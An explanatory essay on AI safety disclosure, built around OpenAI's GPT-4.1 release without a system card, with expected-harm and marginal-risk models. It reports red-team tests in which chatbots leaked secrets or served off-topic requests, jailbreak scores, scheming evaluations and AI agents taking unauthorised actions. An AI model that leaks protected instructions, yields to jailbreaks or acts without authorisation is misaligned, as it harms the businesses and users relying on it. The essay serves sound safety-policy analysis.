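# Whether More Capable AI Models Warrant More Safety Disclosure, and How Risk Scales with Performance

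## The dispute over GPT-4.1 and the documents at issue

Companies that build large language models usually test a new model for safety before release. The standard document for publishing the findings is the system card, which some developers call a model card. It describes the safety tests, their results, and the safeguards that stop or detect harmful use. Some releases get a long card and others get none. Developers often explain the difference by capability, arguing that a more capable model could do more damage and so needs fuller documentation than one with no new capabilities.

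On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It released two smaller versions, mini and nano, at the same time, and all three models were at first available only to developers through its programming interface (API). *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* claims major gains over the older GPT-4o in coding and following instructions, at a lower price. OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 and o4-mini, released the same week, in which it compared their resistance to manipulation with that of the earlier o1.

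When the security news site CyberScoop asked OpenAI for its reasons, a spokesperson pointed to two texts, according to the site's article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One was OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards and reports. The framework names in advance the capability thresholds, or levels of ability, at which OpenAI must add safeguards or reports. The relevant passage covers a release only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an earlier safeguards report does not already address.

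The other document is a 2023 OpenAI blog post, *Moving AI governance forward*. CyberScoop paraphrases it as a promise about where testing resources go, which is slightly inaccurate. The post reproduces a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. Where those commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". One commitment is to publish a safety report for every significant new public release within that scope. GPT-4.1 did not go beyond the frontier, so on OpenAI's reading the company did not have to publish a report for it.

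Both texts leave room for argument. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) dates the revision containing the framework passage to 15 April, a day after GPT-4.1 came out. The passage may explain why OpenAI saw no need to write a card later, but it was not yet the published rule when the model was released.

The 2023 clause is hard to apply because the "current" frontier is ambiguous. A frontier model is usually one at or near the highest general capability of its time, but the clause covers only models that beat the frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, also read the commitments as explicitly aimed at frontier models, so OpenAI did not invent the restriction afterwards. If "current" means July 2023, when the models to beat included GPT-4 and Claude 2, GPT-4.1 almost certainly qualifies. If it means the frontier at the time of each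 model's release, the answer depends on the test. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-4.1 scored lower than o1 on hard science questions (66.3% to 75.7%) but higher on a coding benchmark (54.6% to 41.0%). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a version from that September, uses a different threshold, the most advanced model of the company making the promise.

The critics' reply depended little on whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o throughout its marketing, and GPT-4o was its most popular model among businesses. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security firm SplxAI, told CyberScoop that he therefore expected many businesses to upgrade. Those customers needed to know whether the new model behaved as safely as the one it replaced, which they could not learn from its rank in the industry. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology,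 a policy group, complained to Goldman and Kahn that developers had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models.

### What the tests of GPT-4.1 found

Jurinčić's firm, SplxAI, ran its own comparison within eight days and described it in *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025). The team set up a chatbot for a fictional finance company and gave it a long system prompt (a business's standing instructions for its chatbot). The prompt contained a fake administrator login and a fake payment token, with instructions never to reveal them. The team then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in 11 categories ranging from data theft to profanity, and reported three times as many failures for GPT-4.1.

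For the unchanged prompt, SplxAI gives that figure as "more than 2x" in one place and three times in another. The clearest gap was in off-topic requests and intentional misuse. GPT-4o completed about 9% of requests outside its assigned job, while GPT-4.1 completed nearly 30%. In SplxAI's examples, the finance bot wrote content and code, answered trivia and converted units, which would be a nuisance for a bank but would harm almost no one. The prompt also favoured GPT-4o, because SplxAI had written it for that model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally, and SplxAI suspects that this is why broad prohibitions worked less well on it.

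Editing the old prompt along the lines of OpenAI's advice did not improve the results, but when the team wrote a new prompt from scratch, GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. Jurinčić says the new prompt took four to five hours of work. The team did not try it on GPT-4o, so the test does not compare the two models at their best. SplxAI also sells the testing platform it used, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the company has not released the full list of scenarios. The test is decent evidence that a business that swapped models and changed nothing else got a less secure chatbot, but weak evidence that GPT-4.1 was the more dangerous model.

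In May 2025, OpenAI published its own scores on a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The same week, it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and made GPT-4.1 mini the default for all users. VentureBeat (2025) lists the results on a scale where 1 is best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests, 0.86 on harder ones, and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark, it scored 0.23, the lowest in the range of 0.23 to 0.85 that eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) gives for OpenAI's models.

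In February, in the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported scores of 0.98, 0.83, 0.97 and 0.37 for the older model, GPT-4o, on tests with the same names. GPT-4.1 therefore looks about level with GPT-4o on ordinary refusals and weaker against the best automated attacks. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI may have changed versions or settings between February and May.

A later test by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, does not distinguish GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both models showed willingness to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic used simulated situations to study propensity, which is how often a model takes harmful or unauthorised actions when it can. It did not study how often such situations arise in practice.

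### GPT-4.5, a weaker case with a full card

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a research preview on 27 February 2025, six weeks before GPT-4.1, and published a long system card for it, although its tests had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. OpenAI wrote in the card that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", because it added no new frontier capabilities and scored below o1, o3-mini and the research agent deep research on most tests of dangerous abilities. Yet OpenAI later justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a card by saying that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have treated GPT-4.5 differently because it was the largest language model the company had built, or the company's practice may have changed between February and April.

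OpenAI has a fair argument. Several of its earlier models had already gone through the dangerous-capability tests, and a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold they did not cross. Even in coding, where GPT-4.1 was strongest, it scored 54.6% on a benchmark where deep research scored about 68%, according to the GPT-4.5 card. But this is an inference from general scores. Anybody could have checked it if OpenAI had published GPT-4.1's results on the dangerous-capability tests.

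Developers who replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-4.1 moved to a model without a system card, although GPT-4.5 had one. OpenAI encouraged the switch when it launched GPT-4.1, announcing that it would turn off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July and saying that the new model offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

### What a system card and a safety framework contain

The GPT-4.5 system card, for example, opens with a general account of the training data and methods. It then reports everyday safety tests covering harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts, social bias, and conflicts between a business's instructions and a user's. It also includes findings from two outside organisations. Apollo Research tested for scheming, where a model covertly pursues a goal of its own. METR, which measures what AI agents can do unaided, had access to an earlier version of the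 model for seven days.

The longest part covers hazardous capabilities, meaning those that could directly serve severe harm. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of those at high-school level, 16% at college level and 2% at professional level. On questions about creating a biological threat, the model without its safeguards scored up to 59%, depending on the stage of the process. With safeguards, it scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer. Readers need both sets of scores because the first measures what the model knows and the second measures what an ordinary user can get out of it. OpenAI added that all such results are lower bounds, since better prompting or tools might draw out more.

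A system card describes one model at one time, while a safety framework is a standing policy for all of a developer's models. OpenAI's first framework dates from December 2023, and *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how it worked until the April revision. Staff rated each model in areas such as hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that rating was "high" or lower. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 "medium" overall.

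### Capability gains and efficiency gains

Frameworks of this kind depend on measuring ability, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in the launch table, gives a model a code repository and a description of a bug, and the model must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Small choices about how to run and score the test can change the result. For example, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its machines, and counting them as failures would lower GPT-4.1's score from 54.6% to 52.1%.

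Researchers measure general capability by combining many benchmarks into an index with one number per model. This makes models easy to rank but hides differences between fields, such as GPT-4.1 scoring higher than o1 in coding but lower in science. METR measures the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was around 30 minutes for GPT-4.5.

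An AI model can improve in capability or in efficiency. A capability gain lets a model do tasks its predecessor could not, or do the same tasks more reliably. GPT-4.1 repaired 54.6% of the SWE-bench faults, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o, and it could take in a million tokens (word fragments) of text at once, up from 128,000. An efficiency gain provides the same ability at lower cost, in less time or on smaller hardware. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 mini matched or exceeded GPT-4o on tests of intelligence at 83% lower cost and with nearly half the delay.

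Most releases combine capability and efficiency gains, and GPT-4.1 was also 26% cheaper than GPT-4o for a typical query. The two still need separate treatment because an efficiency gain alone doesn't change the upper limit of what anyone can do with a model. It can change exposure, meaning how widely, how often and with what permissions people use the system. For example, free ChatGPT users were using GPT-4.1 mini a month after its release.

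### Disclosure depth

"More disclosure" is also vague, because a fifty-page card can omit the risk that matters most while a single page of scores includes an embarrassing result. Disclosure depth, the amount a safety document reveals, has five components: the risks covered, the methods, the results (including unfavourable ones), outside review, and timing. OpenAI's two releases differ on some of these and hardly at all on others.

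| Component | GPT-4.5, system card | GPT-4.1, scores on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts, bias, conflicting instructions, weapons, hacking, persuasion, autonomy | Harmful content, jailbreaks, invented facts, conflicting instructions |
| Methods | Test sets, number of attempts, grading, known weaknesses | Names of tests and scoring measures |
| Results | Scores beside those of older models, poor ones included | Scores beside those of other models, poor ones included |
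| Outside review | Apollo Research and METR | None among the four groups of tests |
| Timing | Day of release | A month after the API release |

The hub is candid about bad results, since OpenAI published the 0.23 where anyone could compare it. Its gaps are in dangerous capabilities, outside review and timing. OpenAI described the hub as "a subset" of its safety results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as writing on the hub that it uses the same evaluations in its own release decisions. If it did so for GPT-4.1, it had at least some of these scores in April but did not publish them then.

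OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* divides outside review into independent tests of a model, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. The 2023 commitments require much less. A report within their scope must cover the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, but there is no deadline for publishing it.

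The dispute over GPT-4.1 conflated two questions: whether risk rises with a model's performance, and whether more disclosure is the right response if it does. Even if risk does rise, a developer could respond with stronger safeguards or narrower access and publish nothing further. And a model with no new abilities might still deserve a full system card if millions of people are about to use it.

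## How a performance gain changes expected harm in theory

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but the damage that follows depends on several other things. Analysts in hazardous industries such as nuclear power face a similar gap, and they handle it by estimating an expected loss: the probability of an accident times its cost. For an AI model over one year, a simple version has four factors:

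H = N × q × s × L

H is the expected yearly harm. N is the number of harmful attempts per year, q is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds once past them, and L is the loss from each success. A capability gain mainly affects s, and an efficiency gain mainly affects N.

Attempts can come from users, such as a criminal who asks for help with malware, or from the model itself, such as an AI agent that deletes files without permission. Exposure affects both, because a model with more users and wider permissions has more opportunities to do harm. The number of attempts by the model also depends on its propensity. The formula leaves out harm that involves no attempt, such as bad medical advice that a patient trusts.

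### An invented example

The numbers in this table are made up. In the first row, 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. The safeguards let 100 of them through, two succeed, and each success costs 5 million dollars.

| Case | Attempts (N) | Safeguards fail (q) | Attempt succeeds (s) | Loss per success (L), million dollars | Expected yearly harm (H), million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
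| Starting model | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 10 |
| Capability gain | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | 50 |
| Efficiency gain | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | 100 |
| Capability gain with better safeguards | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |

The efficient model causes twice as much harm as the more capable one, even though it can do nothing new. The capable model with better safeguards causes less harm than the model it replaced. Because the factors multiply, a release that combined both gains and left the safeguards unchanged would cost 500 million dollars a year. To cancel just the capability gain, the developer would have to cut the safeguard failure rate from 0.10 to 0.02.

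The example only proves that this ranking is possible, since different numbers would give a different one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate realistic values for hacking. They described nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable hacking organisations. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage, which together give an expected yearly loss. They also estimated how those numbers would change if attackers had a model with given scores on two hacking benchmarks. They assumed unrestricted access to the model, so q is 1 in the notation above.

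Estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of October 2025, and were higher again with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The reasons given were that attackers also need infrastructure, and that police are more likely to detect attackers who make more attempts. The tenfold rise in the invented example therefore seems too high, since a cheaper model removes only one of an attacker's obstacles.

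Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the study's numbers are weak and advise against using them for decisions. Most came from a language model simulating five security experts. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, and some of the increases they estimated were more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers and partly because of how they set their uncertainty ranges.

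The factors can also affect each other. A capability gain may raise N by attracting people who would not have tried before, or raise L by letting attackers go after richer targets. Murray and colleagues looked for a shift to bigger targets and found no clear sign of one in ransomware, but a possible one in attacks on infrastructure.

An expected value also doesn't show how bad the worst cases could be. An expected harm of $10 million a year could mean two $5 million frauds every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster. A government would probably want to treat these differently even though H is the same. The human experts' estimates had longer tails at higher levels of capability, so a rise in the average may understate what worries people about very capable models.

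### Why the chance of success can jump

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, and a model has the same probability of completing each one, independently of the others. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 99% per step, that probability rises to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. An improvement of nine percentage points per step therefore multiplies s, and so expected harm, by about 17.

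The jump in success depends on the length of the task. On a one-step task, the same improvement raises success by only a tenth. On a 300-step task, a model that is 99% reliable per step finishes about 5% of the time, and it would need 99.9% reliability per step to reach 74%. Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the model can complete tasks ten times as long at about the same success rate.

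Real tasks are more complicated, because models can go back and correct mistakes, and some steps are much harder than others. Murray and colleagues therefore give each stage of an attack its own probability, conditional on success at the previous stage. Where either of two techniques would work, they use the probability that at least one succeeds, which is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) if the techniques are independent.

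A chain of necessary steps can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If one of 30 steps works 1% of the time, perfecting the other 29 still leaves s at 1% or less. Expected harm can then stay almost flat through several generations of models and rise sharply when one of them becomes much better at the weakest step. The simulated experts described something like this for attacks on large infrastructure. They judged that the models of 2025 could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

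The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a mock computer network in which an attacker has to reach nine "flags" in sequence. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for the first three. Models reached the easiest of these increasingly often but seldom reached the other two. These results are a poor guide to the best models of 2026, but they illustrate how an average score can hide the step that blocks an attack.

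*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents sometimes appear safer on complex harmful tasks only because they cannot complete them.

When attempts are inexpensive, repeating them can partly make up for low reliability. With a 4% chance of success per attempt, 25 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. An efficiency gain that allows more attempts can make a rare success likely, even if the chance per attempt stays the same. This only works if failed attempts cost little and go unnoticed. An attacker can repeatedly search a copy of a program for flaws, but may get only one chance to enter a bank's network before someone raises the alarm.

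### Who gets the capability, and when

Efficiency gains in training also change who can build a capable model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this in two stages. Hardware turns money into computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance. If i is the money a developer spends on training compute, performance is p = fₐ(fₕ(i)), where fₕ stands for the hardware and fₐ for the algorithms. Both functions improve over time, with two results:

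- The access effect: a given level of performance costs less to train, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys more performance, so every developer can go further than before.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A new capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The large developer reaches that level first, the medium-sized one follows, and eventually the individual can afford it too. By then the large developer has moved on to something else. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way, starting at a few big companies. They allow for exceptions among specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3.

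In the formula, the performance effect raises s at the leading companies. The access effect raises N because more people have a capable model, and it can raise q because some new developers will have weak safeguards or none.

It is less clear which effect is larger. The basic version of the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) distinguishes algorithmic advances that help at any scale from those that help more at high compute, and the second kind favours the leaders. Leaders also tend to keep their discoveries secret and to increase their spending faster than others. However, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) argues that diminishing returns to compute will let "meek" models, trained with modest resources, approach the performance of the best.

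A leader may stay far ahead on some tasks, such as month-long research projects, while dozens of developers reach the level needed for others, such as writing a good enough phishing email. Pilz and colleagues call such a limit a performance ceiling. Their example is software for reading handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Where a harmful task has a low ceiling, further gains at the frontier add little to s, and most of the growth in harm comes from wider access.

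### Falling prices and the lag of open models

Training costs have fallen quickly in the cases people have measured. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to a fixed accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. These examples are old, but the price of using models has since fallen too, as with GPT-4.1 mini.

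Costs can fall even without a new model. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools. With the best version of that software, the model reached the same 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks as it did with an unoptimised version, while processing about 13% as much text. A disclosure rule that applied only to new models would not have covered this nearly eightfold efficiency gain.

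Access widens most abruptly when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can't withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it afterward. Using external data up to the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models lag the best closed models by four to eight months. The four-month estimate comes from an index of mainstream benchmarks, and the eight-month estimate, an upper bound, comes from METR's time horizons. The institute suggests the estimates may differ because developers who trail the leaders tune their models for well-known benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. If the second explanation is right, eight months is the better estimate for attacks that take many steps.

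The lag matters because safeguards on one model can't protect people from misuse of another. In the last row of the invented table, good safeguards reduced harm to 5 million dollars. Suppose an open-weight model then catches up, a tenth of the attempts move to it, and the people making those attempts remove its safeguards, so that q is 1 for them. The 900 attempts on the closed model now cause 4.5 million dollars of harm, and the 100 on the open one cause 50 million.

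This is why the UK AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. As a capability gets cheaper, it becomes harder to ensure that every model with it is well protected. But strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay criminals from getting cheap and easy access. The institute calls the resulting gap an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. During this period, governments can strengthen their rules and companies can repair their systems.

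The four-to-eight-month lag is only a rough guide to the length of this buffer. Defenders who see a capability coming can start work before any release, and criminals may need extra time to find hardware and skilled people after an open model appears. But criminals may not have to wait for an open model if someone steals the closed model's parameters or gets around its safeguards in the first week. The institute's testers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tried.

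### What defenders gain

Defenders can also use better models to find and repair flaws, which lowers s, or to recover faster from an attack, which lowers L. In the invented example, where only attackers benefited, the capability gain raised harm from 10 to 50 million dollars. If defenders used the new model to block half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, harm would fall to 25 million. They would have to block four-fifths of them to bring it back to 10 million.

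Whether leading developers can use their models to defend against misuse of weaker ones varies by field. Pilz and colleagues argue that the leaders could use their best models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, the leaders could run many more copies than a criminal could afford. Defence may be harder in biology, where even a very good protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Automated defences may also need access to sensitive networks and the authority to act without waiting for a person, and companies may not build them unless governments pay.

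Defenders also need time. A flaw in widely used software stays dangerous until users install the patch, so the same capability gain can raise harm in its first months and lower it later. The length of the adaptation buffer helps determine how much harm occurs before defenders catch up.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people use it.

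Their first example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email, perhaps a deadline reminder with a link, and the malicious part is the page behind the link. The model never receives that page, so it could refuse reliably only by refusing to write emails. Biological weapons raise a similar problem, they argue, because the information is already online and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the result. Most questions along the way are about general biology, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that never stated a falsehood could still help propagandists, who could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves.

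The formula supports much of this. Only s comes close to being a property of the model, and even s depends on the user's skill and the target's defences. N depends on who wants to cause harm, and L on what they attack. In the phishing case, q stays near 1 whatever the developer does, because the request looks innocent. The developer therefore can't achieve the result in the last row of the invented table, where better safeguards more than cancel a capability gain. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which reduce s without changing the model.

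Capability still matters despite this objection. With the other factors fixed, harm grows with s wherever a model helps an attacker at all. The biological example depends on a bottleneck in laboratory work, so it is weaker if models begin to help there, which trials with people can test. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out what the best models let attackers do, to give defenders early warning, which would make little sense if risk were unrelated to capability.

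Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less to accidents and to hidden instructions that trick a model. It is weaker still for a model's own unauthorised actions, because training shapes how likely a model is to take them, although the permissions people give the model determine how much it can do. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, where the output is itself the harm. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it. That seems right, but it leaves open which measures belong where.

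### Marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could already do without it. In the notation above, this is H with the new model minus H without it. They had helped to develop the idea for open models with Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of that framework:

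1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied this to earlier research on misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the added risk was low for automated detection of software flaws and substantial for sexual images made without consent. Such assessments go out of date. The one on software flaws is from early 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute did not test a model that could complete an expert-level hacking task until 2025.

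Developers can reasonably argue from marginal risk that some releases need less scrutiny. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere at the same price, a new model changes none of the four factors and adds no harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this argument for open models that only repeat what is already cheap and accessible. It adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because users can later weaken a model's protections by training it further. OpenAI relied on a similar comparison to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card.

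The added harm should be measured as an absolute amount. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a world without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The choice can determine whether the added risk looks small or large. Suppose expected harm starts at 10 million dollars a year and each new model raises it by 10%. Each increase looks small compared with the previous model, but after ten releases expected harm is about 26 million dollars a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable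 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it could make total risk grow exponentially. The latter highlights open-weight models as a particular concern, because nobody can recall them once the total gets too high.

Some developers go further and use their competitors as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes safety frameworks that let a company weaken its protections if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. This makes some sense for misuse, since a criminal refused by one model can switch to another. But that reasoning depends on everyone switching, and some people give up when the most convenient model refuses. Using competitors as the baseline also gives each company a reason to be careless because it expects the others to be.

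This logic fails for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI companies to badly secured laboratories that experiment on dangerous viruses, each with a 1% chance per month of starting a pandemic. Each extra laboratory adds roughly another 1% a month, however many already exist. AI agents that might take unauthorised actions add risk in the same way, because one company's agent does not stop misbehaving when another company's does. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline without AI. For these scenarios, the whole of N × q × s × L counts as added harm, whatever competitors have released.

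## The arguments for and against tying disclosure to capability

A developer whose new model carries five times the expected harm of the old one could improve safeguards or narrow access without disclosing more. Greater risk therefore does not by itself mean that the developer should publish more about the model. The argument also needs the premise that publication has some chance of changing what somebody does.

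That somebody could be a business choosing between models, a researcher who spots a mistake in a test, a government considering a new rule, or the developer itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, likewise treats transparency as a means to an end. It argues that transparency lays the foundation for accountability but often needs outside verification to achieve it.

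### What a report is worth

The value of a safety report can be written roughly as:

V = p × f × H − C

Here p is the chance that publication prompts a fix that would not have happened otherwise, f is the share of the harm that the fix removes, H is the expected yearly harm, and C is the cost of the report. Suppose p is 10%, the fix halves the harm, and the report costs 1 million dollars. For the four invented models of the previous section, in millions of dollars:

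| Model | Expected yearly harm (H) | Value of the report before costs | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Capability gain | 50 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Efficiency gain | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| Capability gain with better safeguards | 5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The report is worth its cost once expected harm exceeds 20 million dollars a year. This is a reason to document the more capable model and a stronger reason to document the efficient one, even though it has no new abilities and is only cheaper and more widely used.

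This result depends on how much disclosure costs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the relevant information internally. If publishing existing results costs only 100,000 dollars, the break-even point falls to 2 million dollars of harm, and a report is worth having for any of the four models. The case for exempting weaker models is therefore strongest when nobody has tested them yet.

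### Whether disclosure changes decisions

The hardest number to estimate is p. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) gives three conditions for disclosure to work: the audience must understand the disclosure, the audience must have alternatives to switch to, and the resulting pressure must make companies change their behaviour. The paper is about training data, but the same conditions apply to safety results.

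Most ordinary users will never read a system card. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) found that information about security and privacy rarely drove people to adopt an AI product, but uncertainty about it held them back from high-stakes uses. They also considered existing sources of this information ineffective or not credible. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reached the more optimistic conclusion that even incomplete disclosure affects how much people rely on AI systems. But it recommended putting the information beside the AI's advice instead of in separate documentation, which is what a system card is.

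A long card can still help the public indirectly if journalists, academics and nonprofits turn it into something usable. It can also help professional buyers. A business that knew about GPT-4.1's weaknesses on release day could have dealt with most of them by rewriting its prompt, as SplxAI did. So p may be fairly high even for a model whose faults are mostly a nuisance.

A duty to publish may also change how developers behave before anyone reads the result. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that mandatory reporting could discourage developers from cutting corners, because outsiders could check their claims. They also warn that it could do harm, because a developer that must disclose its test results may decide to test less rigorously. They propose a legal safe harbour, which protects companies from liability for what they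 report, together with penalties for misreporting. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also suggested safe harbours, since companies may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress bad news.

### The case for scaling

The simplest argument for scaling disclosure with capability follows from the formula. If a report costs about the same for every model, it makes sense to spend the money on the models with the largest H. This argument supports more disclosure for capable models only to the extent that capability predicts H.

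A better argument is that outsiders know less about new abilities. If a model can only do what older models could, researchers can look at the older models' record. A new ability has no such record, and the developer may be the only one with evidence about it. Readers then learn more from a report, which should raise p.

Bommasani and colleagues use the oil industry to illustrate the danger of leaving such evidence in private hands. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. Some people who commented on a draft of the California report objected that AI companies are more forthcoming. The objection is fair, since many AI companies voluntarily publish unfavourable results. But a developer has more to lose from an alarming finding about its best model. This is a reason for outside checks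 on the most capable models as well as longer reports from their developers.

Scaling disclosure with capability also spares small companies a disproportionate cost. A $1 million report costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million a year, but half for one that earns $2 million.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law that would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. The law would identify them by a combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending. As examples, Anthropic mentions annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, publish a system card when they deploy a model, and update the card if they substantially revise the model. They could redact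 sensitive details, but lying about their compliance would be illegal.

Anthropic argues that views differ on whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and that safety disclosures would give policymakers evidence about whether further regulation is warranted. Disclosure might therefore change what a legislature decides. Anthropic also has an interest in a law requiring disclosure, since it already publishes such documents and the law would mainly oblige its competitors to match them.

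A more serious problem is that revenue and spending do not measure capability. Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on company size because small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. A small budget is a good reason to reduce a developer's costs, but it does not reduce the harm its model could cause. Kolt and colleagues suggest that governments with enough resources could help developers make the required disclosures, which would reduce the burden without losing the information.

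### Should disclosure follow deployment?

If harm depends mostly on where and how people use a model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, perhaps disclosure should depend on use as well. OpenAI wrote a full card for GPT-4.5, a research preview, but not for GPT-4.1 mini, which it made available to free ChatGPT users within a month. A rule based on deployment could have required a full card for GPT-4.1 mini instead of GPT-4.5.

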